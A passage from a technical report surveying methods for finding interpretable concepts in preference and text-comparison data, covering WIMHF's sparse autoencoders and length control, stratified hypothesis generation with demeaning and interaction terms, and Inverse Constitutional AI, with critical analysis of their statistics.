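GPT-5 mini then labels 300 held-out pairs with each candidate. It records +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's activations. The program keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, but discards the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

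This is a useful test for vagueness, because a judge can't reproduce a feature's activations from a description that doesn't make clear which response it fits. But the threshold is low. With 32 features and 300 pairs, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it explains about 3% of the variation in the activations. The average fidelity across all features was 0.33.

The test also uses only pairs on which the feature is active, so it can miss descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds to closing questions and GPT-5 describes it as "engages the user". The judge's labels may agree well with the activations. But the description also fits responses that engage the user in other ways, and most of those would be in pairs the test excludes. The researchers recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of activations.

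### Length enters after the concepts exist

The regression for each feature is

probability that A is preferred = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

A feature with a large β, positive or negative, predicts preference even when the word count is the same. WIMHF also reports a change in win rate, which is the average difference in A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A shows more of the feature and pairs where B does. Since the researchers randomly swapped A and B, an effect of +8 percentage points should mean that the response with more of the feature wins about 54% of the time and the other 46%.

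The method controls for length only when it selects concepts, not when it proposes them. The autoencoder learns from embeddings that still contain information about length, and GPT-5 reads pairs of responses that may differ greatly in length. As a result, of the 160 features with significant fidelity that the paper lists across seven datasets, at least a dozen, on a rough reading, mainly describe how long or brief a response is. In the Tulu dataset, the feature "provides a short, minimal response" is active in 42% of pairs and lowers the win rate by 34 points with the word count held constant.

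These leftover features are hard to interpret. On Reddit, giving a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote is associated with a 29-point higher win rate, while giving detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations is associated with a 10-point lower one. The descriptions are nearly the same, and it is unclear what "long" means when length is constant. The features may differ in ways that the descriptions miss. They may also pick up the part of length that a linear control doesn't remove, like "is the longer response" in the earlier example.

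A developer could apply the control earlier by residualizing the embeddings. For each of the embedding's 1,536 numbers, a regression would predict the difference between A and B from the difference in word count, and the autoencoder would learn only from the residuals. This takes little computation and might free some of the 32 places for other concepts. However, it would still miss curved relationships with length, and it could weaken real concepts that tend to make responses longer. The paper doesn't test this approach.

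The paper also doesn't show how much the existing length control changes the results. The ICLR version states that "length-like" features emerge as preferences without the control, but the appendix it cites for this is about embedding models and random seeds. The October 2025 version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* doesn't compare results with and without the control either. This comparison would be easy to run, since the activations and word counts already exist and only the regressions would change. Without the comparison, we can't say whether the control reversed the order of many concepts, as in the example with "detailed", or only a few.

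### Results on seven preference datasets

The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, then trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset. The table shows how many features passed the fidelity test, how many of those predicted preference, and some examples. The effects are in percentage points, with response length held constant.

| Dataset | Passed | Predict preference | Examples and their effect on the win rate |
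|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Markdown headings, lists and bold text (+19); refuses the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Direct, practical suggestions (+36); prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Generic closing question (+8); uncertain or deflecting answer (−14) |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Neutral, formal tone (+9); won't give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
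| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Informal language or slang (+7); doesn't ask the user follow-up questions (−9) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Formal, institutional measures (+8); fulfils a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Coherent, fluent language (+43); mentions being an AI (−20) |

Many of these are much more specific than "more helpful". One is close to this report's running example. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, responses that end with a question such as "Anything else?" do somewhat better. Follow-up questions also go with a higher win rate on Reddit, but in PRISM, asking the user to clarify or elaborate goes with a win rate 5 points lower. The same behaviour may help in one setting and hurt in another, or the three descriptions may cover different kinds of question.

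To compare datasets more directly, the researchers chose several general concepts and had GPT-5 mini label 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using the same concept descriptions throughout. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it.

The concepts also depend on how the responses were produced, because a method that compares responses can find a preference for something only if the responses differ in it. Participants had the same instructions in both datasets, but PRISM's responses come from many different models, and its features are largely about style, tone and refusals. Community Alignment's responses come from one model that was prompted for four answers with diverse values, and its features are more often about content, such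 as luxury or sustainability.

The refusal feature on LMArena was precise enough to use for relabeling data. It was most active when one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the preference labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest activations and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and accuracy on the rest of the test did not change significantly. This result is better evidence than a fidelity score because it shows that the feature picked out the right examples.

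A less conclusive check used a regression on the 32 features to predict preferences. Its AUC averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) and large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). The paper describes the regression as using only the features as inputs, so length-like features may have contributed to its accuracy.

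Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the strongest features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable (a reader could easily decide whether a response had the property), and 41 were helpful for understanding the preferences. There were only three raters, and they didn't rate any other method's concepts for comparison.

In Community Alignment, people explained some of their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features. The high rate for random features suggests that many feature descriptions are broad enough to fit an explanation by chance.

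### Whether the autoencoder produced the concepts

WIMHF includes an experiment that most of the systems so far lack, in which the researchers replaced the step that finds the differences and kept the rest of the pipeline. One alternative used the 32 numbers in the embedding that varied most between responses. The other used the first 32 principal components, which are the combinations of those numbers that capture the most variation. These are averages over the seven datasets:

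| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Significant fidelity | Significant and non-redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Most variable embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The same language models wrote and checked all the descriptions, so the additional concepts come from the autoencoder, not a better proposer. The autoencoder mainly increased the number of features GPT-5 could describe. Redundancy was low for every method. Among the features with significant fidelity, 92% were distinct with the autoencoder, 84% with the most variable numbers, and 94% with principal components.

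The fidelity test may favour the autoencoder, however, because it uses only pairs on which a feature isn't zero. An autoencoder sets weak activations to zero, so its features are tested on pairs that clearly differ. Embedding numbers and principal components are almost never exactly zero, so unless the researchers also removed their weak values, which the paper doesn't mention, these alternatives were tested on many pairs that hardly differ. A comparison on the same pairs would be fairer. The experiment also leaves out language models that propose concepts directly from examples, but a separate comparison includes one such method, Inverse Constitutional AI, and WIMHF had a larger number of significant concepts there.

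A human reader might not agree that the features counted as non-redundant are all distinct. The researchers counted features as distinct if they differed in meaning, but the paper doesn't say how much they had to differ. The published list for PKU-SafeRLHF contains both "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing" and "fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing", as well as two features for brief replies. Because each feature gets its own regression, two versions of one concept can both count as predictors of preference. When the researchers fitted each dataset's ten strongest features together, 47 of the 50 features across five datasets were still significant. But in a large dataset, two imperfect measures of the same property can both be significant.

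On HH-RLHF, the method was fairly stable when the researchers changed the embedding model or the random seed. They matched each feature with the most similar one from the other run and judged the pairs to be very similar. But one of the five published matches for the change of embedding model is loose, because it pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with one for brief responses that lack detail. If that is the nearest match, a concept about harm may have become one about length in the second run.

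### Why 39.3% is not 18 of 32

The researchers also varied the number of features from 16 to 128 and measured what share were both non-redundant and faithful to their descriptions. Averaged over the seven datasets, the share was 39.3% with 32 features and 29.2% with 128. Using more features didn't improve predictions of preference.

These results are inconsistent with the previous experiment, where an average of 18.0 of 32 features (56%) met the two conditions. Here the average is 39.3%, or 12.6 of 32. Both averages cover the same seven datasets and apparently use 32 features and the same kinds of criteria. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The average number of features with significant fidelity also differs, at 22.9 in the published lists and 19.6 in the table above.

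Possible explanations include that the researchers used a stricter threshold for redundancy when they varied the number of features, wrote one description per feature instead of choosing the best of five, or trained new autoencoders. The October 2025 version has the same feature lists but neither of the two experiments, so the researchers probably ran them later, perhaps with different settings. Until the cause is known, it is safest to compare numbers only within one experiment, such as 18.0 with 10.7 but not with 12.6.

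Although the share of features that give distinct, faithful concepts falls from 39.3% to 29.2%, the number of such concepts rises from about 12.6 to about 37.4, because there are four times as many features. In Community Alignment, it rose from 24 to 72. The researchers conclude from the unchanged accuracy that the additional features are "largely redundant", but accuracy can't show this, since a new concept may have nothing to do with preference. They do acknowledge that the number of features is a judgement call. A developer who wants a short, readable list would probably do better with 32 features. Someone looking for rare behaviours might prefer 128 and accept more duplicates, which a later step could merge.

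### When length is a consequence of the concept

Controlling for length can remove part or all of a true finding when the concept itself makes responses longer. If raters like answers with examples, and an example takes 60 words, the extra length is a result of the concept rather than a confounder.

Suppose raters give 0.5 points for the example itself and 1 point for every 100 additional words. Adding a 60-word example raises the rating by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points, but the estimate with length held constant is 0.5. If raters rewarded only length, the estimate would be zero, but adding the example would still raise the rating by 0.6 points.

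The controlled estimate only compares examples with the text that would otherwise fill the same space. If two responses have the same length and only one contains a 60-word example, the other has 60 words of something else. An estimate of zero means that raters like examples about as much as that other text, so examples may still have value.

Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found some evidence that length affects the judgments of language models by changing the amount of information in a response. If the same is true of people, word count is partly a proxy for information, and controlling for it penalises concepts that make a response informative, such as "detailed".

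Refusing tends to make a response short, so refusals may lose votes both for refusing and for being short. The estimate of −31 points on LMArena holds length constant, so it leaves out any votes lost for being short. If users there prefer longer answers, the full effect of refusing is probably larger.

The correlations alone can't show whether length is a confounder or a consequence. Perhaps some models write more about everything, and their long answers happen to contain more detail. Or perhaps adding detail makes the answers long. Either explanation could produce the example's correlations of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.40, with the same partial correlation of 0.03.

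The best reply to this objection is that holding length constant suits some purposes. It helps someone who already knows that raters like longer answers and wants to know what else they like, or someone worried that a reward model will learn to favour padding. But a developer deciding whether to add examples to a chatbot's answers needs to know the full effect of adding them, including the effect of the extra words. WIMHF makes the control optional and states that the features it finds may not cause the preferences.

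### Matched lengths and two estimates

Matching on length can help in choosing examples, and it can also replace the regression. Hu et al. use matching in AdapAlpaca, which measures how often one model's responses beat a set of reference responses by comparing the two sets within the same length intervals. Matching doesn't assume that length has a linear effect, so a concept like "is the longer response" can't gain much from length if the intervals are narrow. But like regression, matching removes the effect of a 60-word example.

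A developer could also create matched pairs by editing responses, such as by shortening the longer one. A commenter on *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that such edits can accidentally change other features. Shortening a response may also remove its final punctuation, which a preference model might react to. Cutting a closing question in the running example would have a similar problem.

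Editing responses is still the most direct way to separate a confounder from a consequence. The developer could add an example to some responses and filler of the same length to others, then have people rate both. If the examples raised ratings and the filler did not, the added length alone couldn't explain the increase. This requires new ratings, so it is practical only for a few important concepts.

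For all the others, reporting the correlation both with and without the length control takes almost no extra work. "Ends with a question to the user" would have a correlation of 0.15 without the control and 0.14 with it, so controlling for length barely changes that finding. "Detailed" would have 0.30 without it and 0.03 with it. A reader would see that preferred answers are more detailed, but that these data don't show whether raters value detail for anything beyond length. If only the 0.30 were published, the developer might treat "detailed" and "longer" as separate discoveries, while the 0.03 alone would hide the fact that preferred answers are more detailed.

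### Completeness, relevance and other confounders

Controlling for length does not remove confounding by variables unrelated to length, such as whether a response solves the user's problem. Suppose that, in a dataset of programming answers, the concept "explains the code with comments" has a correlation of 0.25 with preference and 0.10 with length. Complete solutions contain more comments, so the concept also has a correlation of 0.50 with completeness, which has a correlation of 0.50 with preference. Controlling for length leaves a partial correlation of 0.23 between the concept and preference, while controlling for completeness leaves zero, because 0.50 × 0.50 equals the original 0.25.

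Completeness is harder to control for than length because someone has to judge it. If a judge's errors reduced both correlations with completeness from 0.50 to 0.40, a partial correlation of 0.11 would remain, and the comments would wrongly seem to matter. Where tests exist, the developer could run the code against them instead of relying on a judge. WIMHF avoids a related problem by leaving out questions with objective answers, because the researchers expected correctness to dominate preferences on those questions and text embeddings to be poor at detecting correctness.

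Holding length constant did not remove the problem of relevance. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower even with length held constant. Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be more eco-friendly.

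The autoencoder's input includes only the two responses, not the prompt, so it can't easily represent "brings up something the user didn't ask about". Instead, it represented the topic that most often had this fault. Including the prompt in the embeddings barely improved preference prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF, including it along with terms for how prompt and response interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. A judge could rate relevance separately, and the regression could include that rating alongside the word count. The sustainability finding would still matter to a developer who trains on this dataset, because a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

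## Holding known groups constant: conditional hypothesis generation

Many confounders are groups rather than numbers like word count. For example, politicians from US states with far more public land than others talk more about national parks. A proposer that compares Republican and Democratic speeches can then report "mentions national parks" as a party difference, although the subject isn't inherently partisan. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, by Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), takes this case from earlier research on political language. In their approach, the researcher names the relevant groups in advance, and the program looks for differences within them. Statisticians call each group a stratum, meaning a set of texts that share a value of a known variable, such as topic or period.

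### Differences that an overall comparison misses

Suppose models A and B have both answered the same 1,000 prompts, and 50 of the prompts are medical. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | 50 medical prompts, A and B | 950 other prompts, A and B | Overall difference | Average of the two strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "asks about symptoms before advising" | 60% and 10% | 0% and 0% | 2.5 points | 25 points |
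| "uses bullet points" | 50% and 40% | 50% and 40% | 10 points | 10 points |

On medical prompts, A asks about symptoms six times as often as B does, which a developer of a health product would want to know. But a ranking by overall difference puts bullet points first. Xu and colleagues call this problem stratum imbalance.

A difference can also change direction between strata. Here are invented results for "ends with a question to the user" on another set of 1,000 prompts:

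| Prompts | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice (500) | 40% | 10% | +30 points |
| Programming (500) | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
| All (1,000) | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

Xu and colleagues call this sign reversal. Both models have a clear habit, but the overall comparison doesn't show it. Pooling has hidden effects in model evaluation too. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training a model to be fairer on one attribute significantly reduced fairness for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts, but no side effects were apparent when the researchers pooled all contexts.

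Xu and colleagues give Simpson's paradox as an example of sign reversal, but in its classic form the strata agree. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes a drug that looks beneficial overall but is harmful in every age group, which can happen when the treated and untreated patients differ in age. The distinction matters because the first of the two methods below can correct the drug example but not the table above.

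### Subtracting stratum means and reweighting

Both methods use a sparse autoencoder to find features before a language model describes any of them, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does. The starting point is a lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

prediction error + λ × Σₘ |βₘ|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. The program keeps the features with the largest remaining coefficients, and the language model describes those features in words. The ordinary, or global, lasso ignores the groups.

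The first method residualizes by stratum. If zᵢₘ is the activation of feature m in text i, and yᵢ is 1 for texts from set A and 0 for texts from set B, the program computes

z̃ᵢₘ = zᵢₘ − average of feature m in text i's stratum

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − average label in text i's stratum

This step, called demeaning, removes differences that exist only because the two sets contain different shares of each stratum. If both parties mention national parks equally often within each state, the feature no longer predicts the party. A stratum with texts from only one set contributes nothing, because all its residual labels are zero.

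The program then gives each text a weight wᵢ proportional to 1 / (number of texts in its stratum), so that every stratum has the same total weight. The standard form of the weighted lasso minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × (ỹᵢ − Σₘ βₘ × z̃ᵢₘ)² + λ × Σₘ |βₘ|

In the first table, this corresponds to ranking by the last column, where asking about symptoms comes first.

The weights make the estimates less precise. With 100 medical responses and 1,900 others, the weighted regression is only about as precise as one with 380 equally weighted responses. With 10 and 1,990, that number would be about 40, and a few odd medical responses could determine the result.

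Demeaning also can't recover a difference that reverses. In the second table, the concept averages 25% in both strata, so the two differences still cancel after subtracting that average. Reweighting can even remove a finding. If 800 of the prompts asked for advice and 200 were about programming, the overall difference would be +18 points. That would overstate how general A's tendency is, but the concept would at least be on the list. Weighting the two strata equally would bring the difference back to zero.

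### Letting a feature's effect differ between strata

The second method adds interaction terms, which are products of a feature and a group variable. With C = 1 for programming prompts and C = 0 for advice, the regression score for a text is

Σₘ βₘ × zₘ + δ × C + Σₘ γₘ × zₘ × C

The effect of feature m is βₘ for advice and βₘ + γₘ for programming. If the differences in the second table were coefficients, the closing question would have β = 30 and γ = −60. The program ranks features by the larger of |β| and |γ|, so this one would score 60 and probably make the list.

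This ranking can favor a difference that reverses between strata over a large one that holds in both, which the paper doesn't discuss. A reversal from +30 to −30 points scores 60 and ranks above a difference of 50 points in both strata. The score can also depend on which stratum is coded as 1. A feature with an effect of 50 for advice and 30 for programming scores 50 if programming is coded as 1, but 30 if advice is. The penalty would change these scores but wouldn't fix the underlying problem.

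Xu and colleagues also warn that this approach adds many interaction terms and that most of them would be zero for nearly every text. Each group variable adds one term per feature, so 256 features and ten topics would produce 2,560 interaction terms. If eight of the 256 features are active in a typical text, an average feature is active in about 3% of texts. In a topic with 100 responses, the interaction would have to be estimated from about three of them.

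### Tests with planted differences

The researchers tested the methods on pairs of text sets built from summaries of US congressional bills, which people had already sorted into topics and subtopics. In the imbalance test, each pair contained six topics, three on social policy and three on government and the economy. Within each topic, one subtopic appeared only in set A and another only in set B. For health, A might have bills on mental health and B bills on the drug industry. The methods received the social policy topic labels, but not the subtopics, and had to return three hypotheses that matched the three social policy differences.

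In the most imbalanced setting, set A had 20% of the social policy bills. In the reversal test, five subtopics appeared in A before 2011 and in B afterwards, while five others did the opposite.

The table shows two scores for each test. For similarity, GPT-4.1 judged each proposed hypothesis to be the same as the planted one (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0). F1 measures how closely the bills that the two hypotheses apply to match. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of bills labelled with the proposed concept that have the planted one, and recall is the share of bills with the planted concept that are labelled with the proposed one. The scores are averages over ten random seeds, which determined the choice of subtopics.

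| Method | Balanced: similarity, F1 | Strongest imbalance: similarity, F1 | Sign reversal: similarity, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.750, 0.711 | 0.723, 0.684 | 0.716, 0.788 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.700, 0.533 | 0.730, 0.534 | 0.448, 0.335 |
| Demeaning only | 0.530, 0.406 | 0.517, 0.378 | 0.454, 0.398 |
| Interaction terms | 0.407, 0.280 | 0.357, 0.211 | 0.600, 0.576 |
| Global lasso | 0.557, 0.394 | 0.393, 0.230 | 0.484, 0.362 |
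| Random examples | 0.280, 0.248 | 0.347, 0.228 | 0.418, 0.381 |
| Prompt with group labels | 0.330, 0.410 | 0.057, 0.080 | 0.224, 0.325 |
| Prompt without group labels | 0.323, 0.325 | 0.067, 0.090 | 0.210, 0.269 |

For each planted difference, the oracle gave the language model 20 bills correctly split between the two sides. The random baseline used 20 bills split arbitrarily.

Each method beat the global lasso on the problem it was meant for. At the strongest imbalance, the global lasso did little better than random examples, while demeaning and reweighting matched the oracle on similarity, though not on F1. Under sign reversal, interaction terms raised F1 from 0.362 to 0.576. The p-value for that gain is 0.002, the lowest the researchers' test can give with ten seeds, so interaction terms must have produced the higher F1 in all ten.

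Neither method helped with the other problem, so the researcher has to know which problem the data have, or inspect the differences in each stratum before choosing a method.

The first method's two steps, demeaning and reweighting, also had different effects. Demeaning made no difference when the sets were balanced, but it kept the scores from falling as the imbalance grew. Reweighting added about 0.17 to 0.21 in similarity at every level of imbalance, including none. According to the paper, the 1,200 bills on government and the economy form a single stratum, while each social policy topic is a stratum of 400. Reweighting therefore makes each social policy bill count three times as much as each bill on government or the economy, and only the social policy differences counted towards the score.

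That is a legitimate use of the researcher's knowledge, but a simpler method could use it too. Someone who knows the topics could show a proposer some health bills from A and some from B. In the imbalance test, this would give exactly the oracle's examples, because each topic has one subtopic in A and one in B. The oracle had a higher F1 than the reweighted lasso at every level of imbalance. Xu and colleagues don't include a baseline that runs an ordinary method separately in each stratum, so it isn't clear that the more complicated regression is necessary. However, real strata contain more than one difference, and running a proposer in each of 50 small strata would produce many chance findings.

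### Group labels in the prompt

The two prompted baselines in the table show whether a proposer can take the groups into account by itself. One prompt contained up to 100 texts from each set. The other also put the group label before each text and asked for patterns that were strong either overall or within a group.

The labels changed similarity by at most 0.014 in any test. With the labels, F1 rose from 0.325 to 0.410 in the balanced test and from 0.269 to 0.325 under sign reversal, but fell slightly at the strongest imbalance. The researchers also tried 25 and 50 texts per set and replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model. Neither the labels, nor more texts, nor the stronger model consistently improved the results.

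This is good evidence that adding group labels to a prompt isn't a reliable control, since the two prompts were otherwise set up the same way. It may fail because the proposer would have to estimate how common each pattern is in each group and set, then compare those estimates, while reading.

But the experiment doesn't show that statistical methods handle groups better than prompts do in general, although Xu and colleagues conclude that statistical modelling drives the gains. The comparison between the lasso and the prompts changes several things at once:

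- The prompts contained at most 200 texts, while the lasso used all 1,440 training texts in the imbalance test.
- The proposer had to find the differences and choose three of them in one call. It could report a true difference between two defence subtopics and get no credit.
- The researchers chose the autoencoder's settings by how well the resulting hypotheses matched the planted ones on validation data. They did not tune the prompts, and nobody could tune this way on real data, where the right answers are unknown.

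The prompted baselines also scored below random examples on similarity in three of the four tests, counting an intermediate level of imbalance. Since the random examples came with no useful contrast, the proposers could probably recognise topics but may have been reporting other differences.

A prompt can help more when it states what the user wants. In the D5 experiment with distractors, Zhong and colleagues found that stating the goal helped both GPT-4 and an older model, text-davinci-003, whose accuracy rose from 2% to 12%. Most of the benefit depended on a verifier, since without one GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 5% to 8%. So a developer might do better to ask how two models differ on medical prompts than to label every text with its topic, but neither study compares these two prompts.

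### Ten unique hypotheses and four experts

Xu and colleagues also compared demeaning and reweighting against the global lasso on two real datasets. They left out interaction terms because a handbook on systematic reviews suggests that sign reversal is rare. It is unknown whether sign reversal is also rare in language, and the interaction method has no support yet from real text.

The first dataset contains speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, labelled by the speaker's party. The speeches are grouped by whether they discuss policy substantively or cover only procedure, such as scheduling. The second contains transcripts of maths lessons, split into segments of about 7.5 minutes. Each segment is labelled by how well the teacher dealt with students' errors, and the segments are grouped by whether behaviour was managed better or worse.

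Each method returned ten hypotheses per dataset. The researchers matched those with similar meanings by hand, which left two unique hypotheses per method for Congress and three for the lessons. Two experts per dataset rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each hypothesis was, without knowing which method had produced it. They then saw the results for each group and rated how much that breakdown added.

| Dataset | Method | Unique hypotheses | Helpfulness | Value of the breakdown |
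|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Global lasso | 2 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| | Demeaning and reweighting | 2 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Maths lessons | Global lasso | 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| | Demeaning and reweighting | 3 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Both | Global lasso | 5 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| | Demeaning and reweighting | 5 | 3.10 | 2.70 |

The overall result, 3.10 against 2.50, rests on ten ratings per method. The difference is six points in total, and only two for Congress. If one expert had rated two Congress hypotheses one point differently, the gain for Congress would have disappeared.

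For the lessons, two of the global lasso's three unique hypotheses were about managing the classroom, such as telling students to put away materials. The other method found that better-rated teachers checked in with individual students (a difference of 20.6 points) and had students explain concepts to one another (6.6 points), which are closer to what the researchers wanted to study. Its third unique hypothesis, long discussions of units of weight, differed by only 0.6 points overall and looks more like a lesson topic than a teaching practice.

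Conditioning on groups did little to reduce redundancy. In both lesson lists, at least four of the ten hypotheses are rewordings of the idea that the teacher asks students to explain their reasoning. Two distinct features can get almost the same description, even though a lasso tends to leave out features that add little to the others.

Three of the ten Congress hypotheses from demeaning and reweighting were still about procedure, including requests for unanimous consent and the scheduling of votes. Demeaning doesn't remove differences between the parties within the procedural speeches, and equal weights give those speeches as much influence as the policy speeches. If procedural speeches are the smaller group, reweighting increases their influence, which works against the researchers' aim. Someone who cares only about policy should probably leave the procedural speeches out.

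### Groups that are unknown, continuous or mislabelled

The method controls only for groups the researcher supplies. If nobody had thought of states as a confounder, national parks would still look partisan.

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tried to adjust for unlabelled confounders in text. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the topics of real texts, then hid the topics. Their program compared treated texts with untreated texts that had similar autoencoder features. With three topic classes and a true effect of 2, this reduced the average error in the estimated effect from 0.157 to 0.021.

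The results were less useful when a text could have several of five topics at once. Matching still reduced the error from 0.286 to 0.034, but only 0.25% of the treated texts had a match. An estimator that doesn't discard unmatched texts left an error of 0.132. Zhong, Keith and Field also assume that the text existed before the treatment. A developer comparing two models could therefore apply their method to the prompts but not to the responses. The developer is looking for features of the responses that reveal which model wrote them, and adjusting for those features would remove the findings.

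To stratify by a continuous confounder such as length, the researcher has to divide it into intervals, but wide intervals leave some confounding. If "long" means more than 200 words, A's long responses might average 500 words and B's 300. Narrow intervals reduce this problem but leave fewer texts in each stratum. Five topics, four length intervals and three languages make 60 strata, so 2,000 responses would average 33 per stratum. For length, a regression like the one in *What's In My Human Feedback?* is usually more practical.

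Errors in the group labels leave some of the confounding in place. Suppose 80% of A's responses and 20% of B's are about programming, and both models include code in 60% of programming responses and in no others. Overall, A includes code 36 points more often. With correct topic labels, the difference within each stratum is zero. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, about 17 points remain in each stratum, almost half the original difference. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) describes a general result consistent with this example, that adjusting for a misclassified confounder leaves an estimate biased towards the unadjusted one. The Congress groups came from a language model's labels, so they probably contained some such errors.

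An exception arises when the faulty label itself determined which group each text went into. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) explains that if doctors prescribed a drug on the basis of an inaccurate measurement, controlling for that measurement is enough. Similarly, if a program sent prompts to A or B according to an automatic topic label, the developer should control for that label rather than a corrected version.

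### Comparing two models across prompt topics

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that many models perform consistently across categories of prompts, but some do unusually well in just one. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that model rankings vary across ten prompt categories. Neither paper identifies which concepts distinguish the models' responses, but both make it plausible that a model's habits also depend on the topic.

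For the invented comparison at the start of this section, the developer should assign topics from the prompts, not the responses. If A answers a question about tiredness with medical advice and B treats it as small talk, labels based on the responses would put the two answers in different strata and hide the difference.

Because both models answered every prompt, topic can't be a confounder here, and demeaning should change little, as in the balanced test. The groups can still help the developer find habits that are specific to one topic or that reverse between topics. Reweighting helps with the first kind and interaction terms with the second. With only a few topics, though, it would be simpler to run an ordinary proposer once per topic and have the verifier label every concept on all the responses. A table of the results by topic would then show both kinds of habit.

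The 50 medical prompts are enough to confirm a large difference. For "asks about symptoms before advising", the gap between 60% and 10% has a standard error of about 8 points. A gap between 20% and 10% could easily be chance, because its standard error would be about 7 points, and no weighting can fix that. But unlike someone studying old speeches, the developer can collect more data, and another 150 medical prompts would halve the standard error.

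## Merging duplicates and filtering vague concepts: Inverse Constitutional AI

Running a proposer once per topic, or many times on new samples, produces far more candidate concepts than anyone wants to read, and many of them are paraphrases. Most of the systems described so far therefore merge similar concepts or drop weak ones. Inverse Constitutional AI depends on these steps more than most because it proposes concepts from one pair of responses at a time and can propose the same idea again for the next pair.

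### From single pairs to a constitution

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the other end. They take pairs in which someone has already chosen a response and look for the constitution c that best reproduces those choices:

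maximise agreement(original choices, choices a model makes with c), with at most n principles in c

A principle is a hypothesis about preferences in the form of an instruction, such as "select the more polite output". The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair and the choice, then suggests principles of ten words or fewer that could explain it. It normally does this with two prompts, one of which looks for bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced both positive and negative principles.
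2. A program clusters the principles by numerical representations of their wording. The developer sets the number of clusters.
3. The program keeps one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. It records which response the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five. It can also cluster the best principles once more and keep the highest-ranked one from each cluster.

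To check the result, the researchers put the constitution into a model's prompt and measure how often its choices match the original ones. These are some of their results, averaged over six runs:

| Data | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rules, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| AlpacaEval, original choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed choices | 26.9% | 66.4% |
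| PRISM, group A | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1% | 61.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the first row and GPT-4o the others. Only the AlpacaEval rows measure agreement on new pairs. The two PRISM groups are participants from two world regions. One group liked the model Mistral-7b unusually well, and the other disliked Llama-2-7b. Each group's constitution did badly on the other group's choices (37.9% and 50.0%), so the principles capture something about the people or the models they rated.

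But high agreement does not require specific principles. On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o did better when asked to pick the best response than when it followed five principles. On the reversed choices, the opposite of those picks would have matched 72.3% of the time, so a very vague instruction, "pick the worse response", would probably have beaten the constitution there too.

### What testing and merging contributed

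Findeis and colleagues ran their method with individual steps removed, which few of the other systems' developers did. The table shows agreement in percent:

| Data | Full method | Without merging | Without testing and filtering | Five pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rules unrelated to quality | 86.7 | 80.0 | 51.7 | 83.3 |
| Synthetic rules, better answer preferred | 92.2 | 93.9 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
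| Synthetic rules, worse answer preferred | 84.4 | 83.9 | 31.1 | 69.4 |
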